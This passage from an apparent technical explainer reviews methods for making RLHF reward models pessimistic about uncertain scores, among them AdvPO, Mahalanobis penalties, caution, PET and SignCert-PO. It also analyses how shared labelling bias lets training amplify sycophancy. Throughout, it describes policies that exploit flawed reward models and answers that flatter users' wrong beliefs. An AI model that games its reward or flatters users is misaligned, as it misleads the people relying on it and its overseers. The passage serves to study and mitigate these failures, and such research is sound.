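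The formula comes from a theorem that assumes an infinitely wide network, which behaves like a linear model during training. The theorem's bound also contains a constant for errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues drop this constant because it is the same for every response. Dropping it does not change which response has the highest lower bound, but the width of the confidence interval alone no longer bounds the error.

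Another problem is that M adds up the responses individually, whereas Zhu and colleagues built their matrix from the difference between the two responses in each comparison. If both responses in every pair were equally long, the comparisons would contain no information about the value of length, but M would still indicate that length was well covered.

### Training against the worst plausible weights

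Zhang and colleagues use the ellipsoid in a training method called AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization). AdvPO scores a policy by its average reward minus the average reward of a set of reference responses. It computes both averages with the last-layer weights in the ellipsoid that make this difference smallest, and it keeps the usual KL penalty.

Let g be the policy's average features minus those of the reference responses. The worst weights are the fitted weights minus

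(b/√(gᵀM⁻¹g)) × M⁻¹g,

which lowers the policy's estimated advantage by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). This is the penalty on average features from the linear theory. With M and b as before and g = (0.5, 1), the first weight falls by 0.0008 and the second by 0.63. Response B then loses 1.9 points and response A loses 0.3. The method recomputes the weights as the policy moves, so an unusual response loses nothing if the policy as a whole has not moved in that direction.

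The experiments used LLaMA-7B for both the policy and the reward model, with data from Anthropic's assistant dialogues and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. In one set of tests, a 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, 30% of which were then flipped. Without a KL penalty, ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed close to the reference policy and kept a high gold score.

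Zhang and colleagues also measured how uncertainty correlated with the gap between proxy and gold scores during PPO:

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer width, one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Spread of three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Spread of three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

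The last-layer width did at least as well as an ensemble that needs three times the computation. But the width and the gap both tended to rise during training, and any quantity that rose steadily would correlate with the gap. These figures therefore do not show that the width can identify which of several responses to the same prompt is overrated.

In the other tests, the reward model learned from human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of final responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons AdvPO won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

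| Opponent | Dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On dialogues, the margins are between 6 and 12.5 points, with standard errors of 5 or 6. The margins on summaries are larger, but much of the gain seems to come from the reference responses. AdvPO leads PPO by 57 points, but its lead falls to 16 points, with a standard error of about 10, when PPO uses the same reference responses.

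Zhang and colleagues also chose the final models in a way that favours AdvPO. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which is the proxy score that PPO tends to exploit. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. PPO might have done better under the same criterion.

### Distance from ordinary responses

A simpler approach is to penalize a response for differing from those the reference policy usually generates. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this difference in the features of a reward model with an information bottleneck. This model is trained to learn features that predict labellers' choices but contain as little other information about the text as possible.

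If z is a response's feature vector, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the features of the reference policy's responses, the distance is

√((z − m)ᵀS⁻¹(z − m)).

The Mahalanobis distance counts a departure from ordinary responses as large if those responses seldom vary in that direction. Miao and colleagues found that responses that exploited the reward model were consistently far from ordinary ones by this measure, so they subtract a penalty for the distance during reinforcement learning. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the bottleneck's feature space.

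The formula for the Mahalanobis distance resembles the one for the last-layer width, but the two respond differently to more data. M is a sum over the training responses, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles M and shrinks the width by a factor of about 1.4. S is an average, so the Mahalanobis distance settles at a fixed value as the dataset grows. More comparisons could therefore make the reward model far more accurate on unusual responses without reducing the distance.

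Researchers can also use the distance to monitor training. If the features of ordinary responses are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. With two features, only 1% of ordinary responses would have a distance above 3.03. Miao and colleagues track the share of responses beyond such a threshold and suggest stopping early if that share rises.

They checked the pattern of outliers on four language models and 15 datasets. Policies trained with the bottleneck reward model did better than those trained with a standard one in comparisons judged by GPT-4, and adding the distance penalty improved them further. GPT-4 also identified which responses had exploited the reward model, so both findings depend on its judgement.

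### Caution as the reverse of curiosity

Some reinforcement-learning agents receive a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network, and its prediction error is usually larger in situations unlike those it has trained on. The agent receives this error as extra reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract the error from the reward instead, and call the method caution.

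Their fixed network is the first ten layers of the reward model. They train the predictor to reproduce those layers' output on ordinary responses from the language model, without human labels. In best-of-n sampling, they score each candidate by its reward minus a multiple of the squared prediction error.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST, a small open reward model, as the scorer. The predictor trained only on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics questions. The test questions came from GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which is mostly not mathematical. Answers counted as correct only if they matched the known solution. The table shows the highest accuracy for any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

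| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline at large n. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The reward model was evidently misleading there, so those results support choosing typical responses more than correcting a useful score. Even on GSM8K, the best mixture in a separate test gave the penalty a weight of 0.8 and the reward 0.2, after rescaling both to the same variance.

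Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses to easy problems gave the right answer in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted solution first out of 1,000, and caution ranked it 996th. Typical responses follow the format, so choosing them helps even when the penalty contains no information about the reasoning.

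When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialized network as the fixed network, as curiosity methods often do, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Giving the predictor the reward model's full architecture halved its prediction error but lowered final accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%, because it then predicted the features of unusual responses well too.

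Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified linear model. Candidates are normally distributed feature vectors, and the true reward depends only on some of the directions. The learned reward is correct in those directions but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If ρ is the variance of this spurious part divided by the variance of the true reward, best-of-n loses a fraction 1 − 1/√(1 + ρ) of the best achievable reward, or 29% if the variances are equal. With a suitable penalty, the amount of reward lost stays bounded as n grows. Since the best achievable reward grows roughly as √(2 log n), the fraction lost goes to zero.

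The proof assumes that the predictor's training data lie entirely in the relevant directions, while the candidates vary in all directions. But in the experiments, the same language model wrote both the training responses and the candidates. In the linear model, a predictor trained on such data would learn every direction and its error would vanish, so the theorem does not explain the experimental gains. The linear model also does not reproduce the decline measured in the experiments, because its average true reward under best-of-n keeps rising with n.

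### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Instead of computing a separate width, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrain the reward model so that its scores are already cautious. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary reward model and minimizes

average score of the best-of-n choices − average score of reference responses + β × loss on the comparisons.

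Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to each prompt, usually 64, and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw a response from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to narrow the gap between the two scores while keeping its loss on the recorded comparisons low.

This is the same contest between a policy and an adversarial reward model that Liu and colleagues used, but without the KL penalty. With best-of-n, the policy also needs no training, because no other best-of-n rule scores higher under the current reward model.

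Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They used a larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to judge how often Pythia's summaries beat those written by people. The table shows the results of PPO with each reward model.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence | No KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
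| After PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO with the ordinary reward model collapsed, while PPO with the PET model produced the best policy in the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and that the penalty excludes good policies far from the reference. The first conclusion holds in this experiment, but the gain over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty is only 0.6 points. DPO reached 38.8% and χPO 39.2%. In direct comparisons with six baselines, the PET policy won 50.1% to 72.0% of the time.

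PET also improved best-of-n sampling, from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PPO with PET scored 98.3 out of 100, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. The scoring model had also labelled the training data, so its score was the true reward by construction. It measured only sentiment, so it would not have penalized a loss of fluency.

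The theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward models, and it compares PET only with other best-of-n policies that the preference data cover. Best-of-64 can multiply a response's probability by at most 64, so its KL divergence from the policy it samples from is at most log 64, or about 4.2. The PPO policy's KL divergence from the reference policy was 114, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and only the experiment supports the claim that it needs no KL penalty.

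### Advantages that could change sign

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the developer samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often begins when an error in the scores gives an advantage the wrong sign.

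Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the last-layer weights would have to change before the sign flipped. Let A be a response's advantage and D the length of the difference between its features and the group's average features. The smallest such change has length |A|/D, which they call the certified sign-preservation radius. They multiply the advantage by

1 − εD/|A|,

where ε is the size of error in the weights that they want to allow for.

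Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.6, with D = 2 for one and D = 6 for the other. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, so the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3. Training then lowers the probability of the response with D = 6, although the reward model scored it above average.

For positive advantages, this amounts to subtracting a width of εD, as in the LCB rule, but for negative advantages it amounts to adding εD. A response with an advantage of −0.6 and D = 6 ends up with +0.3, so training makes it more likely. This caution applies to each decision to raise or lower a probability, and it can favour an uncertain response that the LCB rule would reject. Ono and colleagues set ε at a quantile of the radii in each batch and allow negative multipliers, so they always reverse a chosen share of the updates.

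The method needs only the reward model's last layer and the current responses, whereas AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, which developers using someone else's reward model may not have. But εD treats errors in every direction of feature space as equally likely, regardless of how much training data there was in each. Ono and colleagues first considered errors in all the reward model's parameters, but this took too much memory.

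The SignCert-PO experiments used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a gold reward model as the judge. The baselines were uncorrected training, an ensemble with the variance rule, AdvPO, and a method that keeps the policy near behaviour found in the data. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings.

### Atypicality, disagreement and calibrated error

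The theorems about pessimism need calibrated widths, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the lower bounds hold for all the responses the search might select. Caution and the Mahalanobis distance measure atypicality, which is how much a response differs from ordinary ones. Disagreement is the spread of scores within an ensemble. Either can be a useful sign of error, but neither measures how large the error is.

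A response can be unlike the training examples and still be scored accurately. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. On Reddit summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 of PPO, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. Scores can also be wrong for responses that resemble the training examples, such as a neatly formatted solution with an arithmetic mistake. Disagreement between reward models does not reveal errors that they all share.

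A developer has to choose a multiplier to turn either quantity into a width. Zhang and colleagues treat b as the radius of a confidence region, but they chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by picking the value that kept uncertainty stable and gave the highest validation reward. The value that performs best need not correspond to any particular δ. The correlations they report also don't show whether the widths are calibrated, because multiplying every width by ten would leave the correlations unchanged.

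Developers can test lower bounds on reward differences directly against labellers' comparisons. If the lower bound on the difference in reward between two responses is 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that labellers should prefer the better-scored response at least 73% of the time. A developer could collect many pairs with that lower bound and measure how often labellers prefer the better-scored response. If up to 5% of the bounds were wrong, the overall rate should be at least 0.95 × 73%, or about 69%.

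Passing this test on ordinary responses would not be enough, because a search does not select ordinary responses. If each response independently has a 1% chance of having a bound that is too high, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 512 draws has such a bound. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound favours those responses.

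## Whether pessimism helps against systematic error

Testing lower bounds against labellers' choices works only if labellers tend to choose the better response. If they share a bias, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still rank responses wrongly, and confidence widths do not reflect this kind of error.

### Regret when the labels are biased

Suppose that with more data the estimate for option i approaches μᵢ + sᵢ instead of the true value μᵢ. The bias sᵢ is positive if the labels overrate the option. The width bᵢ covers statistical error only, so with high probability every estimate mᵢ is within bᵢ of μᵢ + sᵢ. Let a be the truly best option and j the one that the LCB rule chooses. Then

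μⱼ + sⱼ ≥ mⱼ − bⱼ ≥ mₐ − bₐ ≥ μₐ + sₐ − 2bₐ.

The outer inequalities hold because both estimates are within their widths, and the middle one because j has the highest lower bound. Rearranging gives

regret = μₐ − μⱼ ≤ 2bₐ + sⱼ − sₐ.

Without bias, this is the two-width bound from the bandit section. More data shrinks bₐ but does not change sⱼ − sₐ. Only the difference between the two biases matters, so labels that overrate every option equally do no harm. Underrating the best option can do as much harm as overrating a bad one.

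As all the confidence interval widths approach zero, the LCB rule, greedy choice and the optimistic rule all end up selecting the option with the highest μᵢ + sᵢ. So with enough data from biased labellers, it makes no difference which of the three a developer uses.

### An accurate answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user asks a language model to check a calculation that contains a mistake. An accurate answer points out the mistake and is worth 0.7, and labellers rate it without bias. A flattering answer praises the calculation and is worth 0.4, but labellers overrate it by 0.5, so its estimate approaches 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unbiased labellers would prefer the accurate answer 57% of the time, but these labellers prefer it only 45% of the time, which reverses the ranking.

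The table shows what the LCB rule does if both estimates have reached their limits.

| Width, accurate answer | Width, flattering answer | Lower bound, accurate | Lower bound, flattering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.89 | Flattering |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Accurate |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.70 | Flattering |

When both answers are common in the data, the rule picks the flattering one and loses 0.3. When flattery is rare, its larger width reduces its lower bound to 0.60, which is still above its true value of 0.4 but low enough that the rule picks the better answer. With 2.25 times as many labels on flattering answers, the width falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the rule switches to the worse answer.

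A developer who suspects that labellers could be wrong by up to 0.5 about any answer might subtract 0.5 from every lower bound, which is the "blind pessimism" of Buckman and colleagues. In the first row this gives 0.19 and 0.39, so the flattering answer still has the higher bound. In general, if no bias exceeds B in either direction, regret is at most 2bₐ + 2B, with or without the subtraction. The subtraction does correct the reported value, since 0.39 is a valid lower bound for an answer worth 0.4.

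### How training amplifies a labelling bias

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data that found labellers are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. It also proposes a way to audit preference data for a separate bias caused by shifts in the labellers' own state.

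Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated what happens when a developer optimizes a language model against a reward that favours agreement. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief. Let E₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and E₀ the average over the others, where r is the learned reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. Because the best policy under that penalty weights responses by exp(r/β), the probability of agreement rises by

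p(1 − p)(E₁ − E₀)/(pE₁ + (1 − p)E₀).

In the flattery example with p = 0.2 and β = 0.1, training on the true rewards of 0.4 and 0.7 would reduce flattery from 20% of answers to 1.2%. Training on the learned rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 increases it to 65%, and halving β to 0.05 increases it to 93%. Narrower confidence intervals would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly precise estimate of the biased reward.

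Whether optimization increases or reduces agreement can depend on how strongly the developer optimizes. If agreeing responses score lower on average but a few of them score extremely high, a strong KL penalty reduces agreement and a weak one increases it. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, since it amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common across several models and datasets, and that these gaps changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

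### Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

An ensemble trained on these labels would not reveal the bias, for the reason Afrin and Shihab give in their proof about shared errors. Each member's score for a response is the response's true quality plus that member's error. If we add any amount h that varies between responses to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does anything a developer could compute from them.

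If five reward models all score the flattering answer at about 0.9, the answer could therefore be worth 0.9 with no shared error, or 0.4 with a shared error of 0.5. The scores fit both cases equally well, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

Afrin and Shihab's formula for the number of independent members that an ensemble is worth comes from the variance of its mean score's error. If each of J members has an error with variance σ² and the average correlation is ρ, this variance is

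σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement, defined as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, is on average

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided that no member scores all responses to a prompt higher or lower than the others do. The two quantities add up to σ². If correlation rises while each member stays equally accurate, the error of the mean grows by exactly as much as disagreement shrinks. For five members with σ = 1:

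| Correlation, ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Suppose five judges' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Their mean score is then about as precise as the mean of 1.5 independent judges. Subtracting one standard deviation of the five scores lowers the reward by about 0.57, while the mean's error has a standard deviation of 0.82. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.28 and the standard deviation of the mean's error rises to 0.96. The penalty is therefore smallest when the judges share most of their error.

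Afrin and Shihab also bound the regret from choosing the response with the highest mean score out of K. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, average regret is at most 2√(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. For K = 32 and a standard deviation of σ = 1 for each judge's error, the bound is 5.3 for a single judge, 4.3 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 2.4 for five judges with independent errors.

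In their audit of real reward models, they found that four were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also measured overstatement and regret, using answers from two small language models. They selected the best of 32 answers by mean score and treated a separate reward model from the Llama family as the truth. The table gives the results in standardized units.

| Language model | Overstatement, one judge / four judges | Regret, one judge / four judges |
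|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 / 0.80 | 1.80 / 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1.27 / 0.69 | 1.72 / 1.45 |

Adding judges reduced overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced regret by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore make the winning score more realistic without improving the choice as much. The audit tested only one group of four judges and did not compare the groups prompt by prompt, so these differences are only descriptive.

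### How closely uncertainty tracks error

Ensemble disagreement can be a poor measure even of statistical error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people prefer. The members shared a pretrained language model, and each trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

To measure error, they first trained a single model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' predictions, then compared the two.

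The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and reached at most 0.36, for an ensemble of 42. At best, uncertainty explained about 13% of the variation in error. If they were related as in a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the more uncertain of two predictions had the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

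This result is consistent with Gleave and Irving's finding that the reward models' predicted probabilities were well calibrated. When a model gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, labellers preferred it about 70% of the time. A prediction can be uncertain because people disagree about the summaries or because the model has seen too little data. Only the second kind is useful for pessimism, and the ensemble was poor at isolating it.

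Gleave and Irving also used uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label, a method called active learning. Choosing 4,096 comparisons by the ensemble's variance gave no significant improvement over choosing them at random. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because all were fine-tuned from one language model, which fits the later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that varying the pretraining helps. Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, where random selection may already work well.

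Afrin and Shihab tested a related approach in a small pilot, using DPO to train a language model on the prompts that caused the most disagreement. Across three pairs of training runs, models trained this way scored on average 0.023 higher on a held-out reward model than models trained on randomly chosen prompts. The 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not settle whether the approach helps.

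The oracle in Gleave and Irving's test learned from the same labellers as the other reward models, so the test treated any bias in their choices as correct. The weak correlation therefore shows only how well the ensemble detected its other errors. Its ability to detect labelling bias remains untested, although the proof about shared errors gives little reason to expect it to do well.

Newer tests have the same limitation. *RewardUQ* compared predicted bounds on preference probabilities with recorded preferences and found that average violations of the bounds were below 0.01 for the two models it examined in detail. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, and this offset some of their gains in accuracy. In the flattery example, a reward model that gave the flattering answer a 55% chance of being preferred would be perfectly calibrated by this measure, because labellers prefer that answer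 55% of the time.

### When biases are largest on unfamiliar responses

Pessimism plausibly still helps against some systematic errors. A reward model usually has to extrapolate when it scores unfamiliar responses, and many of its errors are largest on them. A confidence interval whose width depends on the amount of data is also widest for these responses, so pessimism would penalize the responses with the largest biases, even though its derivation does not account for bias.

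This argument becomes a guarantee if the bias is never more than c times the width. Each estimate is then within (1 + c)bᵢ of the true value, so multiplying every width by 1 + c gives valid lower bounds, and regret is at most 2(1 + c)bₐ. In the example where flattery is rare, its bias of 0.5 is 1.67 times its width of 0.30. Multiplying the widths by 2.67 gives lower bounds of 0.67 for the accurate answer and 0.10 for the flattering one.

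Widths shrink with more data but biases do not, so c has to grow to cover the bias. Once both answers have a width of 0.01, c must be at least 50, and the rule subtracts at least 0.5 from each estimate. Because it subtracts the same amount from both, the flattering answer still scores higher.

Atypicality scores that do not shrink with more labels, such as the Mahalanobis distance, avoid this problem, but they keep penalizing unusual responses even after the reward model has learned to score them correctly.

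*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument for pessimism with a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise answer a score of 8 and a long answer full of bold type and repeated buzzwords a score of 20. In a group of four responses with an average score of 9, the concise answer's advantage is −0.15 and the long one's is +1.66, so training moves the language model towards the long answer. If the reward model gave the long answer a wide interval because it was unusual, the developer could reduce that answer's influence on training.

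Their method trains the reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, and forms an interval from them. They then adjust the intervals with conformal prediction, using a separate set of rated examples. For each example, they count how many of the predicted slices of the rating scale an interval must include to reach the actual rating. With 999 examples, the 950th smallest count gives intervals that cover a new rating at least 95% of the time. The proof assumes only that the new example's count is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,000.

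That condition holds if the new response comes from the same source as the rated examples, but fails if training or a search selected the response for its high score. The reward model also learns its interval widths from the rated examples, so the width for an unfamiliar response is an extrapolation. The interval is designed to contain the rating that labellers would give, so if they would overrate the response, a correct interval contains the inflated rating.

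Pan and colleagues report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Their method gives uncertain scores less weight in training instead of subtracting a confidence width from them, so the results support using uncertainty estimates more than they support the LCB rule.

How much protection pessimism provides depends on where the bias is. The padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles scored too highly were much longer than usual, so a confidence width based on how well the data cover each length could have been large even though all the ensemble members agreed. If the reference policy already flatters often, however, labellers see many examples of flattery, and the widths are narrow. Training can still greatly amplify this bias, because the formula for amplification contains the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the reference policy agrees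 with false beliefs about half the time.

### Checking quality independently

On some tasks, developers can measure bias directly. Process reward models score each step of a solution by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared these estimates with actual success rates and found them consistently too high, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions. After the reward models were recalibrated against success rates, their errors averaged about zero across the language models and datasets tested. A developer who then picks the highest of many recalibrated scores still faces the ordinary optimizer's curse.

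A few independent checks can be more useful than a very large number of biased labels. Suppose experts can rate flattering answers without bias, and each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 43 ratings, the estimated bias will be within 0.3 of the true value, 0.5, about 95% of the time. In those cases, subtracting the estimate from the flattering answer's estimated reward of 0.9 leaves at most 0.7, so the accurate answer scores higher. But to find the bias, the developer has to either suspect flattery in advance or check a sample of the trained model's responses.

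When developers have no reliable experts or exact answers, they often use another reward model as the reference, which can distort the result in either direction. Noise in the reference looks like an error that the whole ensemble shares, as it did in the earlier count of independent members. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, but measuring it against a reference with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626.

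Measuring the ensemble against two references corrects for the references' own errors. If e is the ensemble's error and η₁ and η₂ are the references' errors, the measured errors are e − η₁ and e − η₂. When all three are independent and average zero, the average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) is the variance of e, because the other terms average zero. In the simulation, this method gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

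Two reward models seldom satisfy this condition. If both references and the ensemble learned from labellers who favour flattery, the same bias appears in e, η₁ and η₂ and cancels in each subtraction, so the measured error is too small. References can also disagree so much that neither is a convincing standard. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models from the Llama and Mistral families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

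The mathematics problems have exact answers, but a guarantee on regret still requires many checks. Afrin and Shihab used pairs of answers to 80 problems to calculate upper bounds on regret for 855 combinations of judges, rules and search lengths. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, while the allowance for having only 80 pairs was 0.61. Every bound was 1, the largest value possible. Reducing the allowance to about 0.017 would take around 100,000 pairs.

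### Collecting different labels

Pessimism can also help against bias when some labels come from a different kind of source. Suppose one reward model learns from ordinary users and another, using the same scale, learns from experts who check the facts. If the users' model scores a flattering answer at 0.9 and the experts' model scores it at 0.4, its minimum score is 0.4. An accurate answer that both models score at 0.7 therefore wins. In an ensemble trained only on the users' labels, every member would overrate flattery.

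Taking the minimum can lead to a worse choice when a source underrates good answers. If the experts dislike plain language and score the accurate answer at 0.3, taking the minimum selects the flattering answer. Averaging the two models' scores would also select it, by 0.65 to 0.50, although each answer has one source that rates it correctly.

Hahami and colleagues recommend asking labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another. A standard comparison records only which response won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. Recording the labellers' confidence would make the estimated uncertainty more accurate, but it would not remove a bias that the labellers hold confidently.

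### Putting a bound on each bias

If a developer knows which responses labellers tend to overrate, a separate allowance for each response can change the choice. Suppose that option i is overrated by at most Bᵢ and never underrated. Then mᵢ − bᵢ − Bᵢ is a valid lower bound, and choosing the option with the highest value gives

regret ≤ 2bₐ + Bₐ − sₐ.

In the flattery example with widths of 0.01, an allowance of 0.5 for flattering answers and none for accurate ones gives a lower bound of 0.39 for the flattering answer and 0.69 for the accurate one. The rule picks the accurate answer, and the bound on its regret is 0.02. The chosen option's bias no longer appears in the regret bound because the option's allowance covers that bias.

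Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this form for sycophancy. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. For a single prompt where training would increase agreement, the penalty is β log(E₁/E₀), which is 0.2 in the earlier example with β = 0.1. It lowers flattery from 65% back to the original 20%. Subtracting the full bias of 0.5 would reduce flattery to 1.2%, but the developer would need to know the size of the bias.

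An allowance that is too large can also cause mistakes. Suppose the user's calculation is right, so the best answer agrees with it. This answer has a true value of 0.7, but the labellers' fondness for agreement raises its estimate to 1.2. A wrong answer that invents a mistake in the calculation has a true value of 0.4, and its estimate is unbiased. Subtracting an allowance of 0.5 for agreement lowers the correct answer's estimate to 0.7, which is still 0.3 higher than the wrong answer's. An allowance of 0.9 lowers it to 0.3, so the rule selects the wrong answer.
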